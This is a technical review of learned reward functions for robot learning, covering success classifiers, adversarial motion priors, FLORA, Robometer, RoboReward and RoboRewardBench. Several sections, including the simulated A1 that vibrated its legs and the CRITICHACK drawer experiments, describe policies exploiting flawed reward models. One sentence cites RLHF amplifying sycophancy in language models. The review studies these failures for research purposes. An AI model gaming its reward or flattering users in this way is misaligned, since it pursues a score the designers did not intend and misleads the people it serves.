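A low success rate is just as hard to interpret. The arm with the fixed classifier may have failed at the mug task because it learned to get high rewards from the classifier without completing the task, or because it never learned to push the mug.

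To tell these apart, researchers could record both the classifier's score and a person's judgment for each attempt. If the classifier scored 200 attempts as successes and the person rejected 30 of them, 15% of the apparent successes would be false positives. A rise in this percentage during training would suggest that the policy was learning to exploit the classifier.

Singh and colleagues already collected data close to this, since they asked people about the recent image that the classifier had scored highest. The share of "no" answers would show how often that image was a failure, and whether that became less common during training. They report how many questions they asked but not how people answered.

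### Learning to move like a dog

A walking robot's task, such as moving at a commanded speed, is often easy to measure, but an acceptable way of walking is hard to describe. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated A1, a four-legged robot, with a reward only for matching the commanded speed and direction. It learned to move by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. The researchers considered this too dangerous for the real robot.

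Designers usually fix such behaviour with extra penalties. The hand-written reward used as the main comparison had 13 style terms, such as penalties for high torque, abrupt changes of command and collisions. Adversarial motion priors, a method from computer animation, replace these terms with a discriminator trained on recorded movement.

The discriminator D looks at two consecutive states, s and s′. Training pushes its output towards 1 if they come from the recording and towards −1 if they come from the robot, by minimising

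average over the recording of (D(s, s′) − 1)²
+ average over the robot's movements of (D(s, s′) + 1)²
+ (w/2) · average over the recording of ‖∇D(s, s′)‖²

The last term, with w = 10, penalises outputs that change steeply near the recorded movements, which makes training more stable. The discriminator's output then determines the style reward:

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D(s, s′) − 1)²)

The robot receives a reward of 1 when the discriminator's output, D, is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. If a movement is equally common in the recording and in the robot's behaviour, the discriminator's best output is 0, so a perfect imitator would always receive 0.75. As with GAIL, the discriminator is useful while the policy is learning but can't be reused as a reward for another robot. The discriminator doesn't use actions, because a recording of an animal contains no motor commands.

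The recording was 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, which the team converted to the proportions of the robot. The full reward was 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the reward for following commands. These are the results in simulation:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual speed (m/s)** | | | | |
| Dog style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
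| 13 hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| No style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Dog style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 13 hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| No style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

Cost of transport is the robot's mechanical power divided by the product of its weight and speed, so a lower number means more efficient movement. The robot trained without a style reward matched the commanded speed best overall, but it used 5 to 13 times as much energy as the dog-style robot, and its policy was unfit for hardware.

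The dog-style robot used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with hand-written terms, and its speed was about equally accurate. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the saving to the efficient gaits that dogs have evolved. The hand-written reward's tiny weight on torque may also have contributed, and raising it might have narrowed the gap. However, the recording is meant to spare designers from adjusting the 13 weights by hand.

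The team varied friction, weight and motor strength during training and then ran the policy on a real A1. The robot followed changing commands, got through a course with sharp turns, and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. The hardware results are mostly descriptions and sample runs, so they give little idea of how often the robot fell.

### The parts people still write

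A recording of a dog doesn't show where the robot should go, so a person still has to write the task reward. Later systems often keep some of the penalties too. *PALO* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained an A1 to follow commands for speed, height and tilt. Its reward adds together a hand-written task reward, a style reward and hand-written regularisation terms, which discourage undesirable movements. *Learning Bipedal Walking on a Quadruped Robot via Adversarial Motion Priors* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2024) used the same three parts to make a simulated A1 walk on its hind legs.

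PALO's reference movements came from the robot itself rather than from an animal. Miao and colleagues first trained the robot on flat ground with extra hand-written reward terms, then used a recording of its movements as the reference for rougher terrain. The style reward therefore passes on whatever the robot learned from the hand-written terms, including any bad habits. Simulated experts trained on the true reward have the same limitation.

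The style reward still seems to have helped. In simulation it made little difference on flat ground, but on stairs and scattered obstacles, robots trained without it kept colliding and almost never finished, while those trained with it completed every test. This comparison used only five tests per condition, all with the same random seed. The real robot then attempted nine kinds of terrain, including grass, sand and wooden stairs, five times each. It failed once in 45 runs, when it hit a step while climbing the stairs.

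In simulation, the robot earned reward for keeping its body at the commanded height. The real A1 has no sensor for body height, so the team could measure only its tilt and left the height part of the task reward unchecked on hardware.

### A reward from five demonstrations

Success classifiers and style rewards are usually specific to one setup. A classifier trained on pictures of one box may not recognise another box, or the same box from a different angle. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) presents FLORA, a method designed to learn a reward from five demonstrations that still works after such changes.

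FLORA calculates progress from the positions of tracked points rather than directly from the image. A person first marks the important things in one picture, such as the gripper, the box and the lid, which takes about a minute. Software then tracks points on them in three dimensions and expresses the points' positions relative to the objects. This removes most of the effect of colour and camera angle.

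Next, a language model writes a short program that turns these positions into a progress score φ. A search procedure tunes the numbers in the program so that the score rises during the demonstrations and the stages of the task appear in the right order. The language model then revises the best programs, as in Eureka, but this requires no policy training.

The final reward adds two kinds of potential-based shaping to a success reward R:

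R + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

Here m is the highest milestone the robot has reached so far in the episode, and Ψ(m) is the total bonus for the milestones up to m. The milestones are included because, under ordinary shaping, the robot loses all its shaping rewards when its progress is undone. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends up with nearly the same total as one that never touched it. Since m never goes down, the arm that almost succeeded keeps some credit.

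Xu and colleagues prove that these additions leave the best policy unchanged, which they describe as eliminating reward hacking by construction. But the proof only shows that the shaped reward is as good as the success reward R. On the physical robot, R comes from a classifier, as in two of SERL's tasks, and the shaping does not prevent a policy from fooling that classifier.

Time limits can also break the guarantee, as with any potential-based shaping. If training treats the time limit as a true end of the episode, the milestone bonus stays in the total reward, and a policy that often comes close to succeeding could score higher than one that succeeds slightly more often.

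The hardware test used a Franka arm and compared FLORA with the success classifier alone and with ReWiND, a reward model trained on a large collection of robot data as well as the same demonstrations. These are successes out of 20 attempts:

| Task | Training time | Classifier alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| | 60 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
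| Inserting a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| | 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On the first two tasks, FLORA mainly saved time, since ReWiND also reached 20 out of 20 within 40 minutes. The bulb was the only task where the robot needed FLORA's reward to have any success within the hour.

The researchers then changed the box task and trained new policies for 30 minutes on the reward they had already learned. This resembles the transfer tests for AIRL, but on a real robot:

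| Change | Classifier alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

FLORA succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts and ReWiND in 12. This is good evidence that one learned reward can work for different positions, views and boxes. These changes mainly affected what the robot saw and where it had to reach. The arm stayed the same and every box had the same kind of hinge, so the test provides little evidence about how the reward would work for a damaged robot or a lid that opens differently.

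In simulation, the researchers ranked a mixture of successful, partly successful and random attempts at eight tasks by their learned rewards, then compared each ranking with one based on the simulator's own reward. FLORA's correlation was 0.80, but it fell to 0.60 when they replaced its program with a neural network that received the same positions. The network's score rose more steadily during successful attempts, but it had seen only successes and could do well on those by learning that progress increases with time. After the objects had moved, the gap was smaller, with a correlation of 0.57 for the program and 0.52 for the network. Much of the robustness may therefore come from tracking objects, with the program adding less than the paper's discussion suggests.

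The demonstrations also have to vary. In a lever-pulling task, the correlation for shifted positions was 0.92 with the original five demonstrations. It fell to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the range of positions, and to 0.13 when all five were clumsy. The correlation for the original positions stayed at 0.89 with the narrow demonstrations, so a test at those positions would have missed the problem.

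FLORA has trouble with tasks that require going backwards. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it out a little and try again, but pulling it out lowers the progress score. In theory the robot regains the lost reward when it pushes the peg in again, so the best policy doesn't change, but the immediate penalty can keep the robot from discovering the manoeuvre. The method also loses track of objects that the arm hides from the camera.

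## Accuracy tests of general-purpose visual reward models

A success classifier usually works for one task, so a lab that wants a robot to learn 50 tasks needs 50 classifiers. A general-purpose reward model is a single network that takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and outputs a reward for that task. Most recent ones start as vision-language models, which have already learned from the web how words relate to pictures. Researchers then train them on recordings of many robots, hoping the models will also give accurate rewards for robots and tasks not in the recordings.

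### Labels from the clock

Training requires videos with rewards attached, and nobody can score a million videos frame by frame. The usual shortcut is to assume that a successful demonstration makes steady progress from start to finish. If the video has T frames, the progress label for frame t is

t / T

In an eight-frame video of an arm putting a bowl on a table, the second frame gets the label 0.25, the fourth gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. A network trained to predict these labels produces a progress reward.

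The labels are rough even for successful attempts, partly because people often keep recording after the robot has finished. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) watched ten recordings from each of their data sources to find where the task ended. A longer version of the paper, *Robometer* (2026), reports that in one collection the task was usually complete 70% of the way through the recording, so t/T would have given a finished task a label of only 0.7.

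The formula gives wrong labels for failed attempts. Suppose the arm lifts the bowl in frame 4, drops it in frame 5 and gropes around until frame 8. The last frame would get a label of 1 even though the bowl is on the floor. Labelling every frame zero would also be wrong, since the arm did lift the bowl. A person could score each frame, but that is expensive, and it isn't obvious what score a dropped bowl should get.

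Many reward models have therefore learned almost entirely from successes. Most public robot recordings also show successes, because labs made them for policies to imitate. With few or no failed attempts in its training data, a network can predict its labels well just by giving high scores to anything that looks like the later part of a demonstration.

### Three ways to supply failures

ReWiND (2025), the reward model that FLORA outperformed on the box task, makes artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. An eight-frame video might run forwards to frame 6 and then back to frame 3, so that the arm appears to undo its work. Robometer, Liang and colleagues' model, does the same, with labels that rise to 0.75 and then fall to 0.375. This method needs no new recordings and works with any video, but real failures rarely look like a success in reverse. In *Position*, Tian,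 Wu and Bajcsy (2026) object that altered successes can't reproduce the mistakes a policy makes when it reacts to its own earlier errors.

Another method keeps the video and changes the instruction. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. The video is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. Language models write the new instructions and check that each deserves its score, on a scale from 1 (no progress) to 5 (finished task). The researchers also cut successful videos short to create attempts that stop partway.

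The researchers who trained the RoboReward model call their method the inverse of hindsight experience replay, which relabelled failed pushes as successes. Their method teaches the network to check which object the robot handled and where that object ended up. But every altered example still shows a competent robot, so none contains a spill or a crushed box. RoboReward's examples of real failures come from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. RoboArena supplied 7,337 of RoboReward's 45,072 training examples.

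Robometer can also learn from real failures that nobody has scored, because its training only requires a label for which of two attempts is better. The better attempt is often obvious without a human rater, for instance when one is a demonstration and the other comes from a folder of failures. Training also compares videos of the right task with videos of other tasks, and forward videos with rewound ones.

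### Robometer's three losses

Robometer is a vision-language model with three added outputs. Training minimises the sum of three losses, each measuring the error of one output:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

For each frame, the network assigns probabilities to ten progress levels between 0 and 1. The progress loss is smaller when more of the probability is near the correct label. A robot later receives the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, as its reward. Training skips the progress loss for failed attempts without a score.

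For the preference loss, the network takes two videos and one instruction, and outputs the probability q that the first video is better. The loss is −log q if the first video is better and −log(1 − q) if the second is. A q of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

The success loss trains the network to predict whether the task is finished in each frame. During robot training, this prediction determines when an episode ends.

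The comparisons are never used directly as a reward, but they help because all three outputs depend on the same network. To tell a failed attempt from a good one, the network has to detect what went wrong, and the progress output can then use that information too.

The training collection has more than a million entries from 21 robot embodiments, plus videos of people. That number counts every pairing of a video with an instruction, so one recording can appear several times. For example, 34,098 recordings of a two-armed robot became 216,911 entries after the team added instructions for each step. About 140,000 entries (13%) come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated, so real robot failures are a small part of the data.

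### Time order and ranking

Researchers commonly test progress rewards by running the model on successful videos and calculating the correlation between each frame's reward and its position in the video. A reward that rises in a straight line scores 1. The test needs no human labels, but a network that ignored the picture and counted frames would also score 1. It also doesn't measure whether the reward stays low during failed attempts, as it should.

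Ranking tests use several attempts at the same task that people have labelled as failed, partial or successful. The researchers compare the model's final reward for each pair of attempts and calculate Kendall's rank correlation, which Booth and colleagues also used. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means the model ranks 82 of every 100 pairs correctly.

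Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer and tested them on new recordings from three universities. The main text reports 976 attempts in this test set, while a table in the longer version lists 571.

| Training | Agreement with time order | Ranking agreement | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
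| With failed attempts added too | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first version ranked only about two-thirds of the pairs correctly, and its final reward was just 0.08 higher for a success than for a failure, so a robot would get little extra reward for succeeding. Judged by time order alone, this version would seem to need no further work.

Time-order agreement did improve from 0.81 to 0.94 when the six test collections are weighted equally. Almost all of that gain came from one collection of 27 attempts by a two-armed robot, where agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.91. Ranking agreement improved in all six collections.

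The team also tested leaving out one kind of comparison at a time. Ranking agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewound videos, to 0.59 without comparisons between good and bad attempts, and to 0.56 without comparisons between different tasks. The artificial failures created by rewinding therefore helped more than the recorded ones, even though the test used real attempts. This is probably because rewinding works on every video and so covers every robot and scene, while the recorded failures come from a handful of collections.

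Ranking agreement also depends on how the network compares videos. It was only 0.33 with the usual Bradley–Terry method, which scores each video separately. Robometer processes both videos together, so it can detect that the bowl is in the rack in one and on the table in the other.

Other reward models did worse than Robometer on the same recordings. The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward reached a ranking agreement of 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, which means much of Robometer's lead came from its larger data collection, not its training method. ReWiND's small network, trained on Robometer's full collection, scored 0.01. GVL asks an existing vision-language model to estimate the progress in each frame, and shuffles the frames first so that the model can't just give each one a higher number than the last. It scored 0.19 with GPT-5 mini.

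Robometer is also much better at recognising the task than at judging how well it was done. In a test of its comparison output, it picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time, but it picked the better of two attempts at the same task only 82.5% of the time.

### RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 examples whose task descriptions don't appear in RoboReward's training data. They had 22 models score each attempt from 1 to 5 and ranked them by their average distance from the correct score. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. The ranking dates from January 2026, so it excludes later models.

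| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.61 | 1.44 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training, so the difference between their two rows is the effect of that training. The training reduced the overall error by a quarter, but it reduced the error on RoboArena attempts by less than a tenth.

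The overall figure mostly measures how well models handle artificial failures. It weights 23 groups of recordings equally, so RoboArena counts as only one of them even though it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples. The other 22 groups come from successful demonstrations, with failures made by changing instructions or cutting videos short. RoboReward has an advantage because its training data contains the same kinds of failures.

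Without artificial failures in its training data, the 4B model's overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena attempts stayed at about 0.80. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from one type of robot, lack variety that the artificial ones provide. They may be right, but the result would be the same if artificial failures mainly helped a model recognise other artificial failures.

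GPT-5 mini's second place is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used it to help create the altered instructions and check the scores. One person then reviewed each test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's explanation. The researchers threw out any example the reviewer rejected, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. On the RoboArena attempts, which human evaluators had originally scored, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B.

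Accuracy also varies widely between robots, which the averages don't show. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels. A lab with an unusual robot can't tell from the overall ranking which model would suit that robot.

Some of the mistakes are basic. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut. Asked to describe the video, the model described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. It gave only 2 out of 5 to another attempt, in which the drawer did open.

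### From test scores to trained robots

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. They took checkpoints of varying accuracy from different stages of one model's training and used them to train policies on three tasks. The checkpoints' accuracy correlated strongly with the policies' success (r = 0.83). This supports using accuracy tests, but checkpoints of one model differ less than models built in different ways.

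They then trained a real WidowX arm on two new tasks. The training method leaves the existing policy unchanged and learns which random numbers to feed into it, so the arm needs little practice. The table shows success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
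| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The comparison with a person shows how much room for improvement is left. For the monkey, the gap is five successes in 20 trials, which could be due to chance.

Liang and colleagues used the same training method on a Franka arm, with Robometer or RoboReward 4B as the reward. The arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The original policy succeeded in 20% of trials. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm handled the wrong object, which ended the episode and wrongly counted it as a success.

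In a harder task, the arm had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The arm tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often scored that step as finished, which let the arm move on to the lid.

Each of these figures comes from 20 trials. For the bowl, the difference between 17 successes and 11 is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference for the corn, 14 against 4, is much more convincing. But more trials of the same trained policy can't show whether a second training run would turn out the same way.

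The comparison also favoured Robometer in some respects. RoboReward is designed to score a whole attempt once, but here it also had to provide rewards during the attempt. Liang and colleagues chose the 4B version of RoboReward because it ranked attempts slightly better in their own test, but the 8B version is clearly more accurate on RoboRewardBench. The reward models' outputs also determined when an episode had succeeded, so the results depend on the quality of both the reward and the stopping rule.

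### An audit on harder tasks

Tian and colleagues tested three other reward models on 723 RoboArena tasks with two to six attempts each: ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to predict progress using a picture of the finished task. They added up each model's rewards over an attempt and checked how often the totals ranked two attempts the same way as the human evaluator's scores, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

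On pick-and-place tasks, the three models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time. On turning objects to a new position and on pouring, agreement fell to the low or mid 60s. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was between 52% and 62%, so at least one model was hardly better than chance.

The test included 427 pick-and-place tasks but only 47 tool-use tasks, so the exact tool-use figures are uncertain. Adding up rewards over time may also have favoured longer attempts. Still, all three models got worse as the tasks got harder, even though they work quite differently.

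The researchers also found mistakes that the models missed. In one video from their own lab, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the rewards from all three models kept rising. In another, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them from a cup onto a plate, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND rose during the spill. Progress labels measure only how close the robot is to finishing the task, and in both videos it was getting closer.

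The audit didn't include Robometer or RoboReward, both of which were trained on real failures from RoboArena. Robometer may have a similar weakness, though. Liang and colleagues tested it as a failure detector on 100 attempts at seven tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, it scored 0.94 for moving a banana but only 0.58 for folding a towel.

### Showing a model real failures

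Tian and colleagues then tested whether examples of bad behaviour would help. GVL made this easy, because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining anything. They tried three kinds:

- Written descriptions of how attempts at the task usually fail made little difference.
- Descriptions with images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but didn't help with tool use.
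- Adding a reward for every frame of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

The frame-by-frame rewards also came from GVL. The researchers used it to score the same two attempts ten times, kept an answer that ranked them in the same order as the human evaluator, and used the rewards from that answer for the worse attempt as the example.

The results suggest that a model needs to be shown both what a failure looks like and when the reward should drop. But the descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, and the researchers don't say whether they excluded the example attempts from the test. If they didn't, part of the improvement could come from GVL having been given the answers.

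Tian and colleagues also consider the objection that the problem is missing information, since a camera can't record force or touch. They reply that people judge these attempts well without feeling the forces either. This is a good answer for a visible spill, but a weaker one for something like the simulated care robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm, because a person watching the video might miss the excess force too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until either has a visible effect.

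### Learning from time order alone

Some newer models still train only on successful demonstrations. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take 11 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and use only their order as labels. They train three versions of a vision-language model. One estimates progress from 0 to 1, one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, and one classifies whether the task is finished. The user chooses the version that suits the job, whereas Robometer combines similar outputs in a single network. A policy trained on the sum of the three rewards performed worse than one trained on any single reward. Dream2Reward (2026) also learns only from successful demonstrations, but it rewards transitions between states.

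Training reduced the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302. That is still large, since always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the videos. But a robot would learn nothing from a constant reward, so average error on frames is a poor guide to whether a reward is useful.

The progress model was useful for training. In simulation, it raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%. Robometer raised it to 57.4%, and the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. RoboReward 8B, the top model on RoboRewardBench, lowered it to 53.4%. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so differences of a few percentage points don't show which model is best.

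On real robots they used the progress model to choose training data. They recorded 60 attempts per task, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. The table shows success rates over 60 trials, with the original Qwen3-VL model for comparison:

| Task | Before | Attempts chosen by Qwen3-VL | Attempts chosen by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
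| Can onto a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Opening a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The drawer task shows that extra training with a bad reward model can make a policy worse. On the tissue task, though, the original reward model did at least as well as the specialised one.

### The same model on different attempts

A reward model's accuracy can change as the policy learns, and a fixed test set can't measure that change. Wu and colleagues measured it in simulation by scoring a policy's attempts from before and after training. Their progress model ranked pairs correctly 80.1% of the time for the original policy and 93.4% for the trained one. For the model that judges completion, the figure rose from 45.4% to 63.9%. The reward models were the same both times, but the trained policy reached the goal more often, and clear successes are probably easier to score.

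Training a robot can also expose a reward model's mistakes. While the Franka arm was learning to move the bowl, RoboReward marked 45 failed attempts as successes, whereas Robometer marked none.

A test average also counts all mistakes equally, which can make a dangerous reward look safe. Suppose a model scores ten of 1,000 failed attempts as successes, an error rate of 1%. A policy will find it hard to exploit these errors if they have nothing in common. But if all ten attempts show a toy held just above the towel, as in one that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks, a policy could learn to hold the toy there every time.

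## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

### Low error is not enough

The toy held just above the towel is an example of a general problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that optimising a learned reward can produce a policy that earns much less true reward than the best possible policy, even when the learned reward has low error on its training data.

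Suppose hovering above the towel makes up 1 in 1,000 recorded attempts. The learned reward gives hovering 1.1 instead of 0 but is right about everything else, including real successes, which get 1. Its average error is only 0.0011, but a policy that maximises this reward hovers every time and never earns true reward. If hovering were one attempt in a million, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the policy would be just as bad. The average error weights each behaviour by how common it is in the data, while training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, however rare it was.

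A low average error does limit how much the optimised policy can lose if the error is small compared with the share of the rarest behaviour in the data. Let ε be the average error, and let every behaviour make up at least a share m of the data. For a worse behaviour to look best, its learned reward must be too high, the best behaviour's must be too low, or both, and these errors can't add up to more than ε/m. The policy's true reward is therefore at most ε/m below the best possible. If the rarest behaviour makes up 1 in 1,000 attempts, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. The required error shrinks with m, so no single nonzero error is low enough for every data set, even among those that cover all behaviours. A robot arm can move in so many ways that most of them never appear in the data, and then the bound doesn't apply.

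Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point reduces the coverage needed from the data, which then mainly have to include behaviour that the policy is likely to reach. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a bound for this case in a theorem that isn't specific to robots. The bound depends on the learned reward's error on the labelled data and on how well those data cover the range between the model trained on the learned reward and the model that the true reward would have produced. Nobody knows the true reward, so in practice that coverage has to be estimated from assumptions about what the true reward might be.

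### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm against two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, to test how this kind of training affects a robot's behaviour. The arm was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. If an attempt failed and the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers counted it as a wrong-object failure. They took the drawer positions from the simulator, which the reward models could not access.

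The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with a single reward at the end of each. The control runs were identical except that the reward was how far the middle drawer had really opened. The table shows the average change over 512 test attempts, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
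|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The published recipe adds a progress reward at every step and stops counting once the success probability exceeds 0.6.

All five runs trained with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points, while changes in the control runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern. A lab that tracked only the success rate would miss this increase and conclude that training with Robometer had worked.

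The effect was smaller with a different initial policy and cabinet layout, where training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Luo and colleagues compared the same test attempts before and after this training. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. This suggests that training mostly taught the arm to pull a drawer open, though often the wrong one.

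They then ran policies from the main experiment on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is uncertain. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the faulty behaviour carries over to hardware, but not that training on a real arm would produce it.

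### Why the accuracy test missed it

A common accuracy measure for a success detector is the chance that it scores a random success higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Robometer reached 0.850 on the initial policy's own attempts, but 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures.

The overall figure hides this because there were only 72 wrong-drawer failures among the 424 failed attempts. In the other 352 the arm mostly made little progress, and Robometer easily told these from successes (0.914). The overall figure is the weighted average:

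(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

If Robometer had guessed at random between successes and wrong-drawer failures, the total would still have been 0.844.

The researchers also rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had opened only the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's score evidently depends on the kind of action and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same flaw.

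*Robometer* reports that its reward model marked no failed attempts as successes while a Franka arm was learning to move a bowl. But in a set of simulated drawer attempts, the same kind of success test passed 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. This may be because the bowl looks different from the objects around it, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position. Whatever the reason, the test's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

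Research on language models suggests testing a reward model on data close to what it will see in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a general benchmark poorly predicted which reward model would train the better language model. That advice is sensible but wouldn't have been enough here, because the 0.850 figure already came from the policy's own attempts. The researchers found the problem only when they separated the failures by type.

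### Which behaviours become more common

A simple model of training explains why both successes and wrong-drawer failures increased. Let p₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces an attempt τ, and p(τ) the probability after training. Training maximises

average of r(τ) − β · average of log(p(τ)/p₀(τ))

where both averages are over the new policy's attempts. The second term is the penalty for leaving the initial policy, and a smaller β allows a bigger change. Now define

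q(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β · log Z − β · average of log(p(τ)/q(τ))

The first term is the same for every policy. The average in the second term is never negative and is zero only if p equals q, so q is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales the result.

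If optimisation is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of attempts with a given outcome then becomes approximately

old share × (1 + (average reward for this outcome − average reward for all attempts)/β)

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs.

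In the drawer task, Robometer's average score over all the initial policy's attempts was 0.32. With β = 5, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 66.8% |

Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but it scores both far above fumbling attempts. Optimising the policy against it therefore makes both outcomes more common and fumbling rarer.

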